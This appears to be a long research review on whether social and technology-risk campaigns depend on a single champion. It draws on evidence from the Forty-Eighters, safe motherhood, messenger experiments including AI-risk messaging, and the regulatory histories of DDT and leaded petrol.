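The best causal evidence comes from the Forty-Eighters, leaders of the failed German revolutions of 1848 and 1849 who ended up in American towns partly by accident. German courts let many of them choose exile over prison. In *Leadership in Social Movements*, Dippel and Heblich (2021) asked whether towns where they settled sent more volunteers to the Union Army in the American Civil War. They describe the method at length in an earlier working paper, *Leadership and Social Movements* (2018).

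Dippel and Heblich traced almost 500 of these exiles. For their first few years in America, most were too busy earning a living to be active in politics. In 1854 the Kansas-Nebraska Act reopened the national fight over slavery, and many began to campaign against it, using much the same arguments about liberty and equality that had got them expelled. Dippel and Heblich also address the problem of memory, because they identified the leaders by what the exiles had done in Germany more than a decade before the war, so success at recruiting soldiers could not affect who was on the list.

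But the exiles had some choice about where to live, and they favoured larger towns with more Germans, which might have sent more volunteers anyway. Dippel and Heblich therefore matched each town that had a Forty-Eighter with towns in the same state that were similar in size, German population and other respects. The matched sample had 54 towns with at least one Forty-Eighter and 207 without. It excluded cities such as Chicago and Philadelphia, because their states had no comparable place.

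Enlistment was about two-thirds higher in the towns with a Forty-Eighter. The median town sent 12 of every 100 adult men, so the increase is about eight more men per 100. Its exact size is a little uncertain because the main coefficients in the working paper imply an increase of about 80% under the formula in its footnote. Either increase is large, since enlisting could easily get a man killed and paid less than farm work.

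Matching can only account for recorded differences, so Dippel and Heblich used passenger lists to address unrecorded ones. Most of the exiles had left in a hurry, alone and with no destination in mind, then spent six to ten weeks on a sailing ship with people who had one. Dippel and Heblich found 152 Forty-Eighters on 136 ships, and 46% of these exiles later settled in a town that a fellow passenger had given as a destination on arrival. When Dippel and Heblich randomly reshuffled the exiles among the ships, the destinations of their new "fellow passengers" did not predict where the exiles went.

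Chance conversations at sea therefore seem to have led some revolutionaries to settle in one town rather than another. Dippel and Heblich used fellow passengers' destinations as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects which towns get a leader but shouldn't otherwise affect the outcome. They used only the part of the exiles' settlement that these destinations could predict, after adjusting for how popular each town was with Germans on other ships. The estimates were not statistically different from those in the matched comparison.

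This method works only if the fellow passengers affected enlistment solely by bringing a Forty-Eighter to town. Passengers who named a town probably went there too, and if political refugees tended to share ships, some of these passengers may have been radicals themselves. Dippel and Heblich partly answer this objection by showing that other Germans who arrived in the same years had no separate effect on enlistment once the analysis included the Forty-Eighters. But that result concerns German immigrants in general, not the ones who sailed with a Forty-Eighter.

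The exiles changed what towns did partly by setting up newspapers and clubs. In the matched comparison, towns with a Forty-Eighter were 22 percentage points more likely to have a German-language newspaper and about 13 points more likely to have a Turner Society. Most of the newspapers were bilingual, so English speakers read them too. The Turner Societies were gymnastics clubs that had become political, and their members often enlisted together during the war. Dippel and Heblich attribute between a quarter and a third of the total effect to the newspapers and clubs, though they consider this calculation only suggestive.

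Speeches may account for some of the rest. Dippel and Heblich searched old newspapers and found 27 reports of Forty-Eighters giving speeches, organising rallies or otherwise encouraging men to enlist. Enlistment rose by about 60% in the week of the event and the week after, then returned to its previous level. When a Forty-Eighter himself enlisted, the rise lasted about as long. The speakers may have come because the town was already excited, and Dippel and Heblich don't claim to have shown cause and effect here.

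Other effects lasted longer. Companies whose captain was a Forty-Eighter had desertion rates 25% to 30% lower, although there were only 22 such captains. Towns where the exiles had lived were also more likely to form a local chapter of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation founded in 1909, half a century after the campaign against slavery. If that link is causal, the advocates changed these towns in a way that lasted without them.

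This study fits collective leadership, with capable organisers in dozens of towns, better than it fits a movement behind one champion. There were hundreds of Forty-Eighters. A few, such as the orator Carl Schurz, became famous, but most had at best a local reputation.

The study compares towns with one another, so it couldn't have detected the effect of a national champion who influenced all of them equally. If Abraham Lincoln's speeches had doubled enlistment everywhere, the percentage difference between towns with and without a Forty-Eighter would have been the same. The study is strong evidence that local leaders can get people to risk their lives, but it doesn't show whether a country needs a national leader to get people to act.

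### When the leading figure goes

Researchers can also study a leader's effect on a field by looking at what happens after the leader dies suddenly, provided the timing of the death is unrelated to how well the field was going. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues did this using the early deaths of eminent life scientists. After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. The new papers by these outsiders were unusually likely to become highly cited.

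Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they preferred not to challenge a field's dominant figure while that person was active, and seldom because the stars kept them out by controlling journals or grants. The same could happen in advocacy. If one person defines what a danger is and what should be done about it, people with a better proposal may take it elsewhere or keep it to themselves.

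It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because newcomers with different ideas are usually good for a science but can split a campaign. A legislature may find it easier to act if everyone who is worried makes the same demand than if it hears five, even if one of the five is better. Azoulay's results show that a dominant figure can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit of unity, and nobody seems to have measured the two together for a political cause.

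Cases in which officials leave government are more informative about policy itself, though the evidence is from individual cases. Arnold compared new approaches to managing wetlands in American states. In one state, the officials behind the change chose competent successors before they left, and the change lasted. In another, the successor couldn't hold the coalition together, and the project ended. Zhu (2018) describes a Chinese official who privatised essential public services in his city. The authorities dropped the reforms after he left.

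The failures suggest that these officials were doing something their colleagues couldn't or wouldn't do. But the successful wetlands case suggests that leaders can make themselves replaceable if they plan for it. The Chinese case has another explanation, because the reforms were very unpopular, and an unpopular policy is likely to end when its sponsor leaves, however well he prepares. Unlike a scientist who dies, a departing official usually has some say in when to go, and may leave because the project is already failing.

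### Safe motherhood without a James Grant

None of these designs suits a global cause that lasts for decades, because there is no similar world to compare ours with. Shiffman and Smith instead tried to work out why the campaign against deaths in childbirth had gained so little support in its first 20 years. They reviewed more than 70 documents and interviewed 23 people central to the campaign, including most of its founders, for an average of an hour and a half each.

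The table sets out their eleven factors, in four groups, and the campaign's difficulties with them:

| Group | Factors | Safe motherhood by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Cohesion among those working on the issue; leadership; guiding institutions; grassroots mobilisation | Rival camps, no widely embraced leader, no lead UN agency, few grassroots groups |
| Ideas | Agreement within the field; a public message that moves political leaders | Agreement that the deaths were neglected but not on the remedy; no message that caught on |
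| Political context | Policy windows; the rules and institutions of the sector | A window from 2000, when the UN adopted its Millennium Development Goals; fragmented health institutions |
| The issue itself | Credible indicators; severity; effective interventions | Deaths hard to measure and fewer than from other major causes; no simple remedy |

The interviewees felt the lack of a leader keenly. "Safe motherhood doesn't have a Jim Grant," one said. "Where's the ambassador?" Grant had been the best-known champion of child survival. Several people in the safe motherhood campaign seemed able to play a similar part but didn't. Shiffman and Smith think a widely embraced leader might have helped the campaign overcome its divisions, weak institutions and lack of grassroots support.

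The campaign's divisions could equally have been the cause of its lack of a unifying leader, rather than the result. For years its members disagreed over whether to concentrate on screening pregnant women and training traditional birth attendants, or on emergency care for complications. Interviewees described competing camps and people who treated disagreement as betrayal. Anybody prominent enough to lead had probably taken a side, which would have made them unacceptable to the other. Many considered Allan Rosenfield, who co-wrote an influential article on the subject in 1985, the campaign's most effective champion, but not everybody accepted him.

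The comparison with child survival doesn't show which came first, because Grant had many other advantages. Shiffman and Smith report that about 10.6 million children under five were dying each year, compared with about 529,000 women from causes related to pregnancy and childbirth. UNICEF was the obvious agency for child survival, whereas four UN agencies ran separate and sometimes competing programmes on safe motherhood. Nothing as simple as a vaccine could save women who developed complications in labour.

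The campaign still made some progress without a leader. Influenced by the Millennium Development Goals, Britain's aid department raised its spending on maternal and newborn health from £0.9 million in 2001–02 to £16.2 million in 2005–06. The leaders of India and Nigeria, the two countries with the most maternal deaths, publicly demanded action from their own governments. Funding remained far short of the need, which one estimate put at an extra $1 billion for 2006 alone. But a UN target had given many governments a common demand at the same time, which is part of what people expect a champion to do.

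An institution also framed the issue, with mixed results. World Bank officials chose the name "safe motherhood" because they thought the Reagan administration, which was hostile to family planning abroad, couldn't oppose it. According to one interviewee, feminists disliked the term, and women's groups never took up the issue. A well-connected champion might have foreseen this reaction, but might also have picked the same name for the same reason.

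All of this evidence depends on the memories of people who had spent years on a disappointing campaign and knew of a more successful neighbouring one. They could describe what they lacked but could not know what would have happened with it. Shiffman and Smith doubted that any one factor was decisive and wanted comparisons of several causes to find out which factors matter most.

Shiffman and other colleagues later made such a comparison of the international networks that work on tuberculosis, pneumonia, tobacco, alcohol, maternal deaths and newborn deaths. In 2016 they reported that networks were most likely to have an effect when their members agreed on a persuasive account of the problem and its solution, and built a coalition that reached beyond the health sector. Neither condition obviously requires a champion. But with six networks and many possible influences, the comparison can't show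 how much any one influence contributed.

### Applying these findings to dangerous technologies

Technology risks differ from these cases in ways that affect which findings apply to them. Mintrom could compare 48 legislatures because they all faced the same question in the same years. Researchers could use his method where states or cities regulate a technology separately, and it would help to record who the advocates are before anyone knows which bills will pass. A treaty on nuclear weapons offers no similar set of separate cases, because a few governments decide together and an advocate who influences one of them changes the situation for the others.

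The Forty-Eighters were also unusual in asking for something that any man of military age could do that week, which was to enlist in a war everybody knew about. The effect of a speech was gone in a fortnight. People who hear a speech about a danger that may arrive in 20 years have no similar way to act on it. For a slow-moving risk, the newspapers, the clubs and the later NAACP chapters are therefore a better guide than the speeches. They suggest that an advocate who leaves an organisation behind does more good than one who draws crowds, though a good speaker may find it easier to start the organisation.

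An advocate on technology risks would probably also face more opposition than Merryn did. Few people would have campaigned against Erin's Law, whereas the companies that make a technology usually have money, expertise and a strong interest in who writes the rules. If an advocate persuades an understaffed legislature, a company may offer the same legislature its own experts. Vallett's explanation would then apply to companies as well as advocates, and the champion's advantage could be much smaller than it was for Merryn.

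Of these cases, safe motherhood most resembles a slow-moving technology risk. Its harm accumulated for decades, experts disagreed and no single government was in charge. But it is also the case where the effect of leadership is hardest to separate from other influences. Antimicrobial resistance has much the same features and would raise the same difficulty. The towns with Forty-Eighters give far better evidence of cause and effect, but they involved a kind of leadership and a kind of action that most technology campaigns don't have.

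A more convincing test would start with a list of technological dangers drawn up when experts first raised them, including those that never materialized. Researchers would record who led each cause every few years and follow every cause long enough to see whether governments acted. If a leading advocate died or fell ill unexpectedly, the researchers could check whether official attention to that cause dropped more than it did for similar causes whose leaders stayed active. There may be only a few dozen such dangers in a century, so even this test might detect only a very large effect.

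## Experiments on who delivers the warning

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with historical comparisons by randomly assigning who hears a warning from whom. If two large groups read the same warning under different names, a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the name. But most such experiments last a few minutes, and they test only one part of a champion's work, persuading people who are already paying attention.

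### The same words under different names

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran this kind of experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI saves energy, and others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

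| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| **AI saves energy** | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| **AI consumes energy** | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the ratings by about 50 points, compared with about two at most for changing the messenger. The negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on a similar scale. The messenger clearly mattered for only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that result could easily be due to chance.

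But the two messengers differed little, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. Both versions relied on the authority of science, and neither used a famous person. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating, by Hafner and colleagues (2019), that varied the messenger more widely, comparing four who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. It also found an effect of framing but not of the messenger.

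Even telling people that a machine wrote the message seems to make little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies and varied the stated author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average regardless of the label, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*.

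The source mattered a little more in an experiment on false information. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne gave 2,049 people warnings from a social media platform, other users, an AI system or fact checkers. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false information, and the AI system's reduced it slightly more than the rest. But warnings from other users didn't make people less willing to share it. A warning label contains almost no argument, so readers have little to judge it by except its source. Many people who hear about a technical danger also have little else to judge the warning by.

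*When Celebrities Speak* (2019), by Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, found that fame had a clear effect on how people responded to vaccination messages on Twitter. The researchers persuaded 46 well-known Indonesians and organisations to let them post from their accounts at random. The celebrity either wrote the message or passed on one that an ordinary user had written. When a follower shared it again, the next readers saw the original author but not a celebrity who had only passed it on. These readers were far more likely to like or share messages that carried a celebrity's name than similar messages that did not.

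There was only suggestive evidence that the Indonesian campaign changed beliefs. These experiments imply that a famous name does more to spread a warning than to make it convincing. Survey experiments would miss most of that advantage because they pay all participants to read the text.

### Famous names in the AI debate

Studies that use real AI advocates have mostly failed to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case at Harvard that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares matched answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded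 AI development would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. But nobody heard the same arguments from a less prominent speaker, so Soares's reputation may have contributed nothing. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree.

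*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that had a similar problem despite random assignment. AI experts read a passage by Stuart Russell (who wrote a leading textbook), Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Each passage made a different argument, so if Russell's had done best, readers might have been responding to his standing or to what he wrote.

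In one set of focus groups, a script about an event worked better than one citing famous names. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on "dial tests", in which people register their reactions while a message plays. The first script, which cited the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second instead described how AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and had a sizable effect. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack. However, Engagious rewrote its messages between the two rounds, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, and company heads are odd messengers for a warning about their own products.

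Asking people who they trust seems an easier way to find a messenger. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), Americans' trusted sources on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post, proposes an organisation that would train trusted messengers, as Climate Outreach does in Britain.

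People do not always know what they will respond to, though. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised test of Facebook advertisements for Extinction Rebellion talks, which reached more than 350,000 users in three British cities. Focus groups had said they preferred a polite invitation, but urgent instructions got more engagement. Similarly, someone who says they trust university researchers most may respond more to an actor or a neighbour.

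### What the Social Change Lab trial tested

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a preregistered trial (the researchers had recorded their plans in advance) with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about an AI harm, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

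The index appears to rate the harms relative to one another, because the top harm scored exactly 100. The score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Such an index commonly rescales each measure so that the lowest harm gets 0 and the highest gets 100, then averages the results. A harm that came first on every measure would score 100, and one that came last on most of them could score 14. A wide gap on this scale can represent a small difference in behaviour. If 24% of people signed after reading about one harm and 28% after reading about another, those percentages could become 0 and 100.

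*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk also mobilised people least, but the other concerns ranked differently. Jobs, which ranked in the middle in the British trial, were near the top along with children. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, covered by Neuroscience News, reading about existential threats increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

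The research above concerns the message rather than the speaker. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to vary the harm and measure both intentions and actions such as signing a petition, but not to vary the speaker. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which covers research with 8,255 Americans, likewise lists metaphors, values and issue frames as the things to test. It is therefore unknown whether the extinction warning would have done better coming from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher. A reputation may help most when the claim sounds far-fetched, in which case a champion would add the most to warnings about extinction. But people who find the danger too remote to act on might feel the same whoever described it.

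### The "Greta Thunberg effect"

The best-known study of a champion's effect on the public, *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal and colleagues, 2021), surveyed about 1,300 American adults on how familiar they were with Thunberg and whether they intended to take part in climate activism. Those who knew more about her were more willing to act. They also believed more strongly that people acting together could make a difference, and the researchers proposed that this belief links familiarity with Thunberg to willingness to act.

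Thunberg may well have inspired some of them, but the same pattern would appear even if she had inspired nobody. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 400 follow climate news closely. Of these, 80% know of Thunberg and 50% are willing to protest. Of the other 600, 30% know of her and 10% are willing. Within each group, people who know of her are no more willing to protest than people who don't. Yet across the whole population, 36% of those who know of her are willing, compared with 16% of those who don't.

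The association remained after the researchers controlled for people's general support for climate activism. But someone with activist friends might still hear about Thunberg from them and join a protest because those friends asked. A randomised study could show some people a speech by Thunberg and others the same speech by an unknown teenager, though this would be difficult now because so many people already have an opinion of her.

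### One expert or most of them

The agreement of many experts might add more to an argument than fame does. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Telling people once that scientists agree raised their estimate of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the scientific claim itself by only 0.12. In a bell-shaped distribution, this second effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

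These experiments show that a consensus message has a small effect, but they don't test whether it works better than a single respected expert. Testing that would require a third group that hears the same claim from one named scientist. The scientist might be less persuasive than the consensus, because one person can be mistaken or eccentric, or more persuasive, because one person is easier to remember.

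AI campaigners also have a less settled consensus to report. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But in a survey of AI researchers the same year, which Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The gap implies that a minority was much more worried than the rest. An honest consensus message could say that many experts think the danger deserves attention, but not that they agree it is likely.

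### Messengers with a party

A messenger's identity makes the most obvious difference when political loyalty is involved. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised poll by POLITICO and Public First in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. His endorsement had a larger effect than those of other Republican lawmakers, on some measures more than double. His opponents, however, would give up roughly $33 a month in savings rather than support a bill he endorsed.

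One person can therefore outweigh colleagues from the same party, though few campaigners will ever have a president's following. The same experiment shows that such a person can also provoke hostility in the other party. Where a law needs votes from both parties, enthusiasm in one may not make up for hostility in the other. Ma and Miles (2025) similarly found, in two experiments, that support for a hypothetical trade agreement fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

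AI has been less partisan than most issues. *How new issues become polarized* attributes early bipartisan support for American AI policy partly to the lack of established party cues. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a large gap but the smallest of any issue tested. AI may be becoming more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher.

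A champion whom voters identify with one party could speed up this division. A coalition that includes both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon gives each side somebody it trusts, which is a good reason to prefer such a coalition while neither party has claimed the issue. But each side may also be put off by the member it dislikes, and experiments that test one endorsement at a time can't show which effect would be stronger.

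### From a survey answer to a law

Most of these outcomes are only distantly related to legislation. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share information on social media, as Resilience also reports. None of the eleven interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that would have trees planted, and several got them to do less. How effective an advocate looks could therefore depend on whether a study measures sharing or effort.

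Some experiments do measure real political acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses in two preregistered experiments and found that AI could move people to act as well as change their minds. A chatbot has no personal following, so a known individual evidently isn't necessary to get someone to act once. But company lobbyists may press a legislator about a bill for three years. The people who signed a petition in the first year would have to write, turn up and vote in the third, after news coverage had faded. Legislators may not notice changes in private behaviour at all. Almost one in four Britons said in September 2026 that stark warnings had led them to use AI less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

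No published experiment appears to compare a single AI champion with a coalition. A useful one would give every participant the same warning and the same demand, such as a licensing law for the most powerful AI systems. Researchers would randomly vary whether the warning came from a famous advocate, an unknown person with the same qualifications, a named organisation, a cross-party coalition or an unnamed source. Several famous advocates would have to take part, because results from only one might reflect that person's charm or politics. Researchers would record whether participants signed a petition and wrote to their representative, then invite them to act again after six months and after two years.

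The experiment would have to be large. If 25% of people signed for the coalition and 28% for the champion, researchers would need about 3,400 people in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would be nearly as big as the whole Social Change Lab trial.

Such an experiment would still measure only persuasion. To test access and persistence, researchers could work with campaigners to randomly assign state legislators to repeated visits from a well-known advocate, from a coalition's delegation or from neither. They could then track bill sponsorship and votes for several sessions. Legislators talk to one another, though, so some of the effect could spread between the groups.

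## Pesticides, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Governments took much longer to restrict DDT, leaded petrol and the gases that damage the ozone layer than a trial would last, even one that followed legislators for several sessions. The harm from each built up over decades, so these histories are a fairly direct test of whether slow-moving risks need a champion. The three cases also had different kinds of advocates. The famous advocate for restricting pesticides died early in the campaign. Two stubborn scientists, little known outside their fields, campaigned against leaded petrol. Chemists, diplomats and, at a late stage, a manufacturer supported restrictions on the gases that damage the ozone layer.

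### DDT before and after Rachel Carson

DDT kills insects on contact and remains effective for months. The US Army used it against typhus in the Second World War, and the American public could buy it from 1945. Its persistence was also a problem, because DDT collects in body fat and becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* published the articles that became Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*.

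Some Americans worried about DDT long before Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*. According to Distillations' *Beyond Silent Spring* (2017), Minnesota banned its sale soon after the war, and a Georgia farmer named Dorothy Colson spent the late 1940s trying to start a movement against it. In the late 1950s Marjorie Spock, an educator, sued the federal government to stop it from spraying her Long Island home. The New Republic recounts that her research and trial transcripts became a key source for Carson.

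So Carson was not the first to notice the danger. But Colson's movement never gained wide support, and *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, concluded that people had been "generally unaware" of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring*. Both accounts can be right if the people who worried early on were a scattered minority.

Comparing Carson with Murray Bookchin gives a rough idea of what she added. Bookchin also warned about farm chemicals in June 1962, in *Our Synthetic Environment*, published under a pseudonym, but his book reached far fewer readers (Oxford University Press, *A prescient voice on climate change*, 2015). Carson already had three recent best-sellers, and Saylor Academy's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* gives her existing popularity as the main reason her book stood out. *Divergences on the Left* (McCord, 2008) puts more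 weight on how the two wrote and what they wanted. Carson drew on familiar American ideas about nature and asked for changes in federal policy, while Bookchin's criticism of urban, technological society implied more radical change. Two books are too few to separate these explanations, and a famous author making Bookchin's argument might also have failed.

Carson's warning reached the White House within weeks. On 29 August 1962 President Kennedy told reporters that officials were looking into pesticides, particularly since "Miss Carson's book", according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. His science committee reported the following May and set a goal of eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. Carson testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1963 and died in April 1964, when farmers could still legally spray DDT on their crops.

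The committee had also recommended closing a loophole in pesticide registration, which the Department of Agriculture itself wanted closed. Under the law at the time, if the department refused to register a pesticide, the manufacturer could demand registration "under protest" and keep selling it. Congress ended this in 1964 and created a procedure for cancelling registrations. The change proved important because later campaigners could go to court to enforce that procedure.

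### The eight years without her

Those campaigners started locally. Charles Wurster, one of the scientists involved, recalled in an interview with the Environmental Defense Fund that Long Island residents had spent ten years writing letters to stop a mosquito commission from spraying DDT on the marshes. By his account, a lawyer and a group of scientists went to court in 1966, and a judge halted the spraying within weeks. The judge eventually threw the case out, but nobody sprayed DDT on Long Island again. Ten of the campaigners founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967. Rosner (2015) says they modelled it on the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund, which had won the Supreme Court case against segregated schools in 1954.

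Other people campaigned against DDT separately. In Wisconsin, Lorrie Otto and a citizens' group obtained a state hearing that took 27 days of testimony and led to a state ban, according to *DDT on Trial in Madison*. In California, a boycott led by the United Farm Workers pushed the state into banning DDT on grapes and dozens of other crops in 1970.

Scientists had also found better evidence than Carson had. A British researcher measured peregrine falcon eggs in museum collections and found that the shells had suddenly become 18% thinner in 1947, the year after DDT went into use worldwide. Because the timing alone couldn't prove that DDT was responsible, researchers in Maryland fed captive kestrels as much DDT as wild birds were getting. These kestrels laid eggs with shells 15% thinner than those of kestrels fed no DDT.

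In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel every registration of DDT. He began cancelling some and said that he was still investigating the rest. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that this wasn't enough. It interpreted the 1964 amendment to mean that any substantial question about a pesticide's safety obliged the government to start cancellation, after which the manufacturer had to prove the product safe. Calling for more study is a common way to put off a decision about a slow-moving risk, but by doing so the Secretary had conceded that there was such a question, so the government had to start cancellation.

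By then the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken over pesticide regulation. Its hearing on DDT lasted seven months and heard 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner favoured keeping the essential uses, but the agency's first head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him. In *Opinion of the Administrator* (1972), Ruckelshaus found that the long-range risks of using DDT on cotton and most other crops outweighed any benefits. His ban took effect at the end of 1972, with exceptions for public health, a few minor crops and exports. The industry appealed and lost in December 1973. *Toward a Noisier Spring* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974) described this defeat as apparently the final round of a ten-year battle.

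American use of DDT was already falling before Carson's book. It peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and was just under 12 million by the time of the ban in the early 1970s, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). The Department of Agriculture had begun to phase out its own spraying in 1958. Public concern and regulation contributed to the decline, but so did resistant insects and better alternatives.

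The historian Elena Conis argues in *How to sell a poison* that behind-the-scenes manoeuvring by big business did more to get DDT banned than the change in public opinion after *Silent Spring*. No company held a patent on DDT, so the large chemical firms could earn more from patented replacements, and tobacco companies wanted to sell to European countries that were phasing it out. The New Republic's reviewer doubts that the tobacco companies influenced the ban much. Some of the industry also wanted to keep DDT. The EPA hearing was requested by 31 firms that sold DDT products, and the industry then fought the ban in court.

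Carson's main contribution was therefore to frame the problem and bring it to the president's attention. Others had noticed it before her, and others did nearly all the work that took persistence. She didn't found an organisation to succeed her, but Wurster had read *Silent Spring* before he wrote the newspaper letter that led to the Long Island lawsuit. Somebody might well have sued anyway, because residents were complaining before the book came out. It is less likely that Congress would have changed the law as early as 1964 without her.

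### Two scientists against leaded petrol

Leaded petrol stayed on sale for more than 70 years even though it killed people early on. Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924, workers making it at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports seven deaths there and at least twelve at two other plants, while *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports five at Bayway.

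Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. Despite their warnings, sudden deaths and newspaper headlines, the Public Health Service concluded in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat. For decades afterwards, most of the data on lead's toxicity came from one laboratory in Cincinnati, partly funded by companies that profited from the additive.

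Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because lead from his surroundings kept contaminating the rock samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published a paper disputing the assumption behind official reassurances about lead. Toxicologists regarded the amount in an ordinary American as natural because nearly everybody had about that much. Patterson estimated that it was about 100 times what people would carry if there were no industry. If he was right, researchers could learn little about lead's harm by comparing ordinary people with one another, because there was no unexposed group.

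The amount of lead in petrol makes his claim easier to believe. According to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Americans used 89 billion gallons of petrol in 1970, and each gallon contained about 2.2 grams of lead. That is about 196,000 tonnes of lead, or nearly a kilogram per person.

Because of his position on lead, Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry and the Public Health Service, and the National Research Council left him off the panel that reviewed airborne lead for the EPA. Bridbord and Hanson, who helped develop the federal lead regulation, write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that several people who worked on that review had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries. The EPA did not base its own health assessment on the panel's 1972 report, but the lead industry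 used the report for public relations.

The government first moved against leaded petrol to protect the emission controls on new cars, and Patterson had little to do with it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required steep cuts in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars. Carmakers met the limits by fitting catalytic converters, in which a thin layer of metal helps turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metal and ruins it. The reference publisher EBSCO dates the EPA's rule on protecting emission controls to 10 January 1973 and its rule on protecting health, especially children's, to 6 December that year.

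Accounts of why lead was removed from petrol differ partly because they describe different rules. Barry Nussbaum, who was the EPA's chief statistician for more than a decade, says that the agency first wanted unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters. In Mother Jones' summary of his account, the fall in airborne lead was "basically a happy accident". Bridbord and Hanson call the December rule a clear example of science affecting policy and give much of the credit to the EPA's leaders. They were involved in the rule themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but the December rule did have a health rationale that the January rule lacked.

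Converters alone would have removed lead only gradually, because drivers could keep using leaded petrol in their old cars. If owners scrapped a tenth of the remaining old cars each year (an invented rate), 35% would still be on the road after ten years and 12% after twenty. To protect people in the meantime, the EPA also had to reduce the amount of lead in leaded petrol. The additive's manufacturers challenged this health rule in court, and the D.C. Circuit finally upheld it in 1976.

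In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman published evidence that lead harmed children even at levels that caused no obvious illness. He collected baby teeth, which store lead, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and compared a high-lead group with a low-lead group. The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and their teachers more often described them as distractible.

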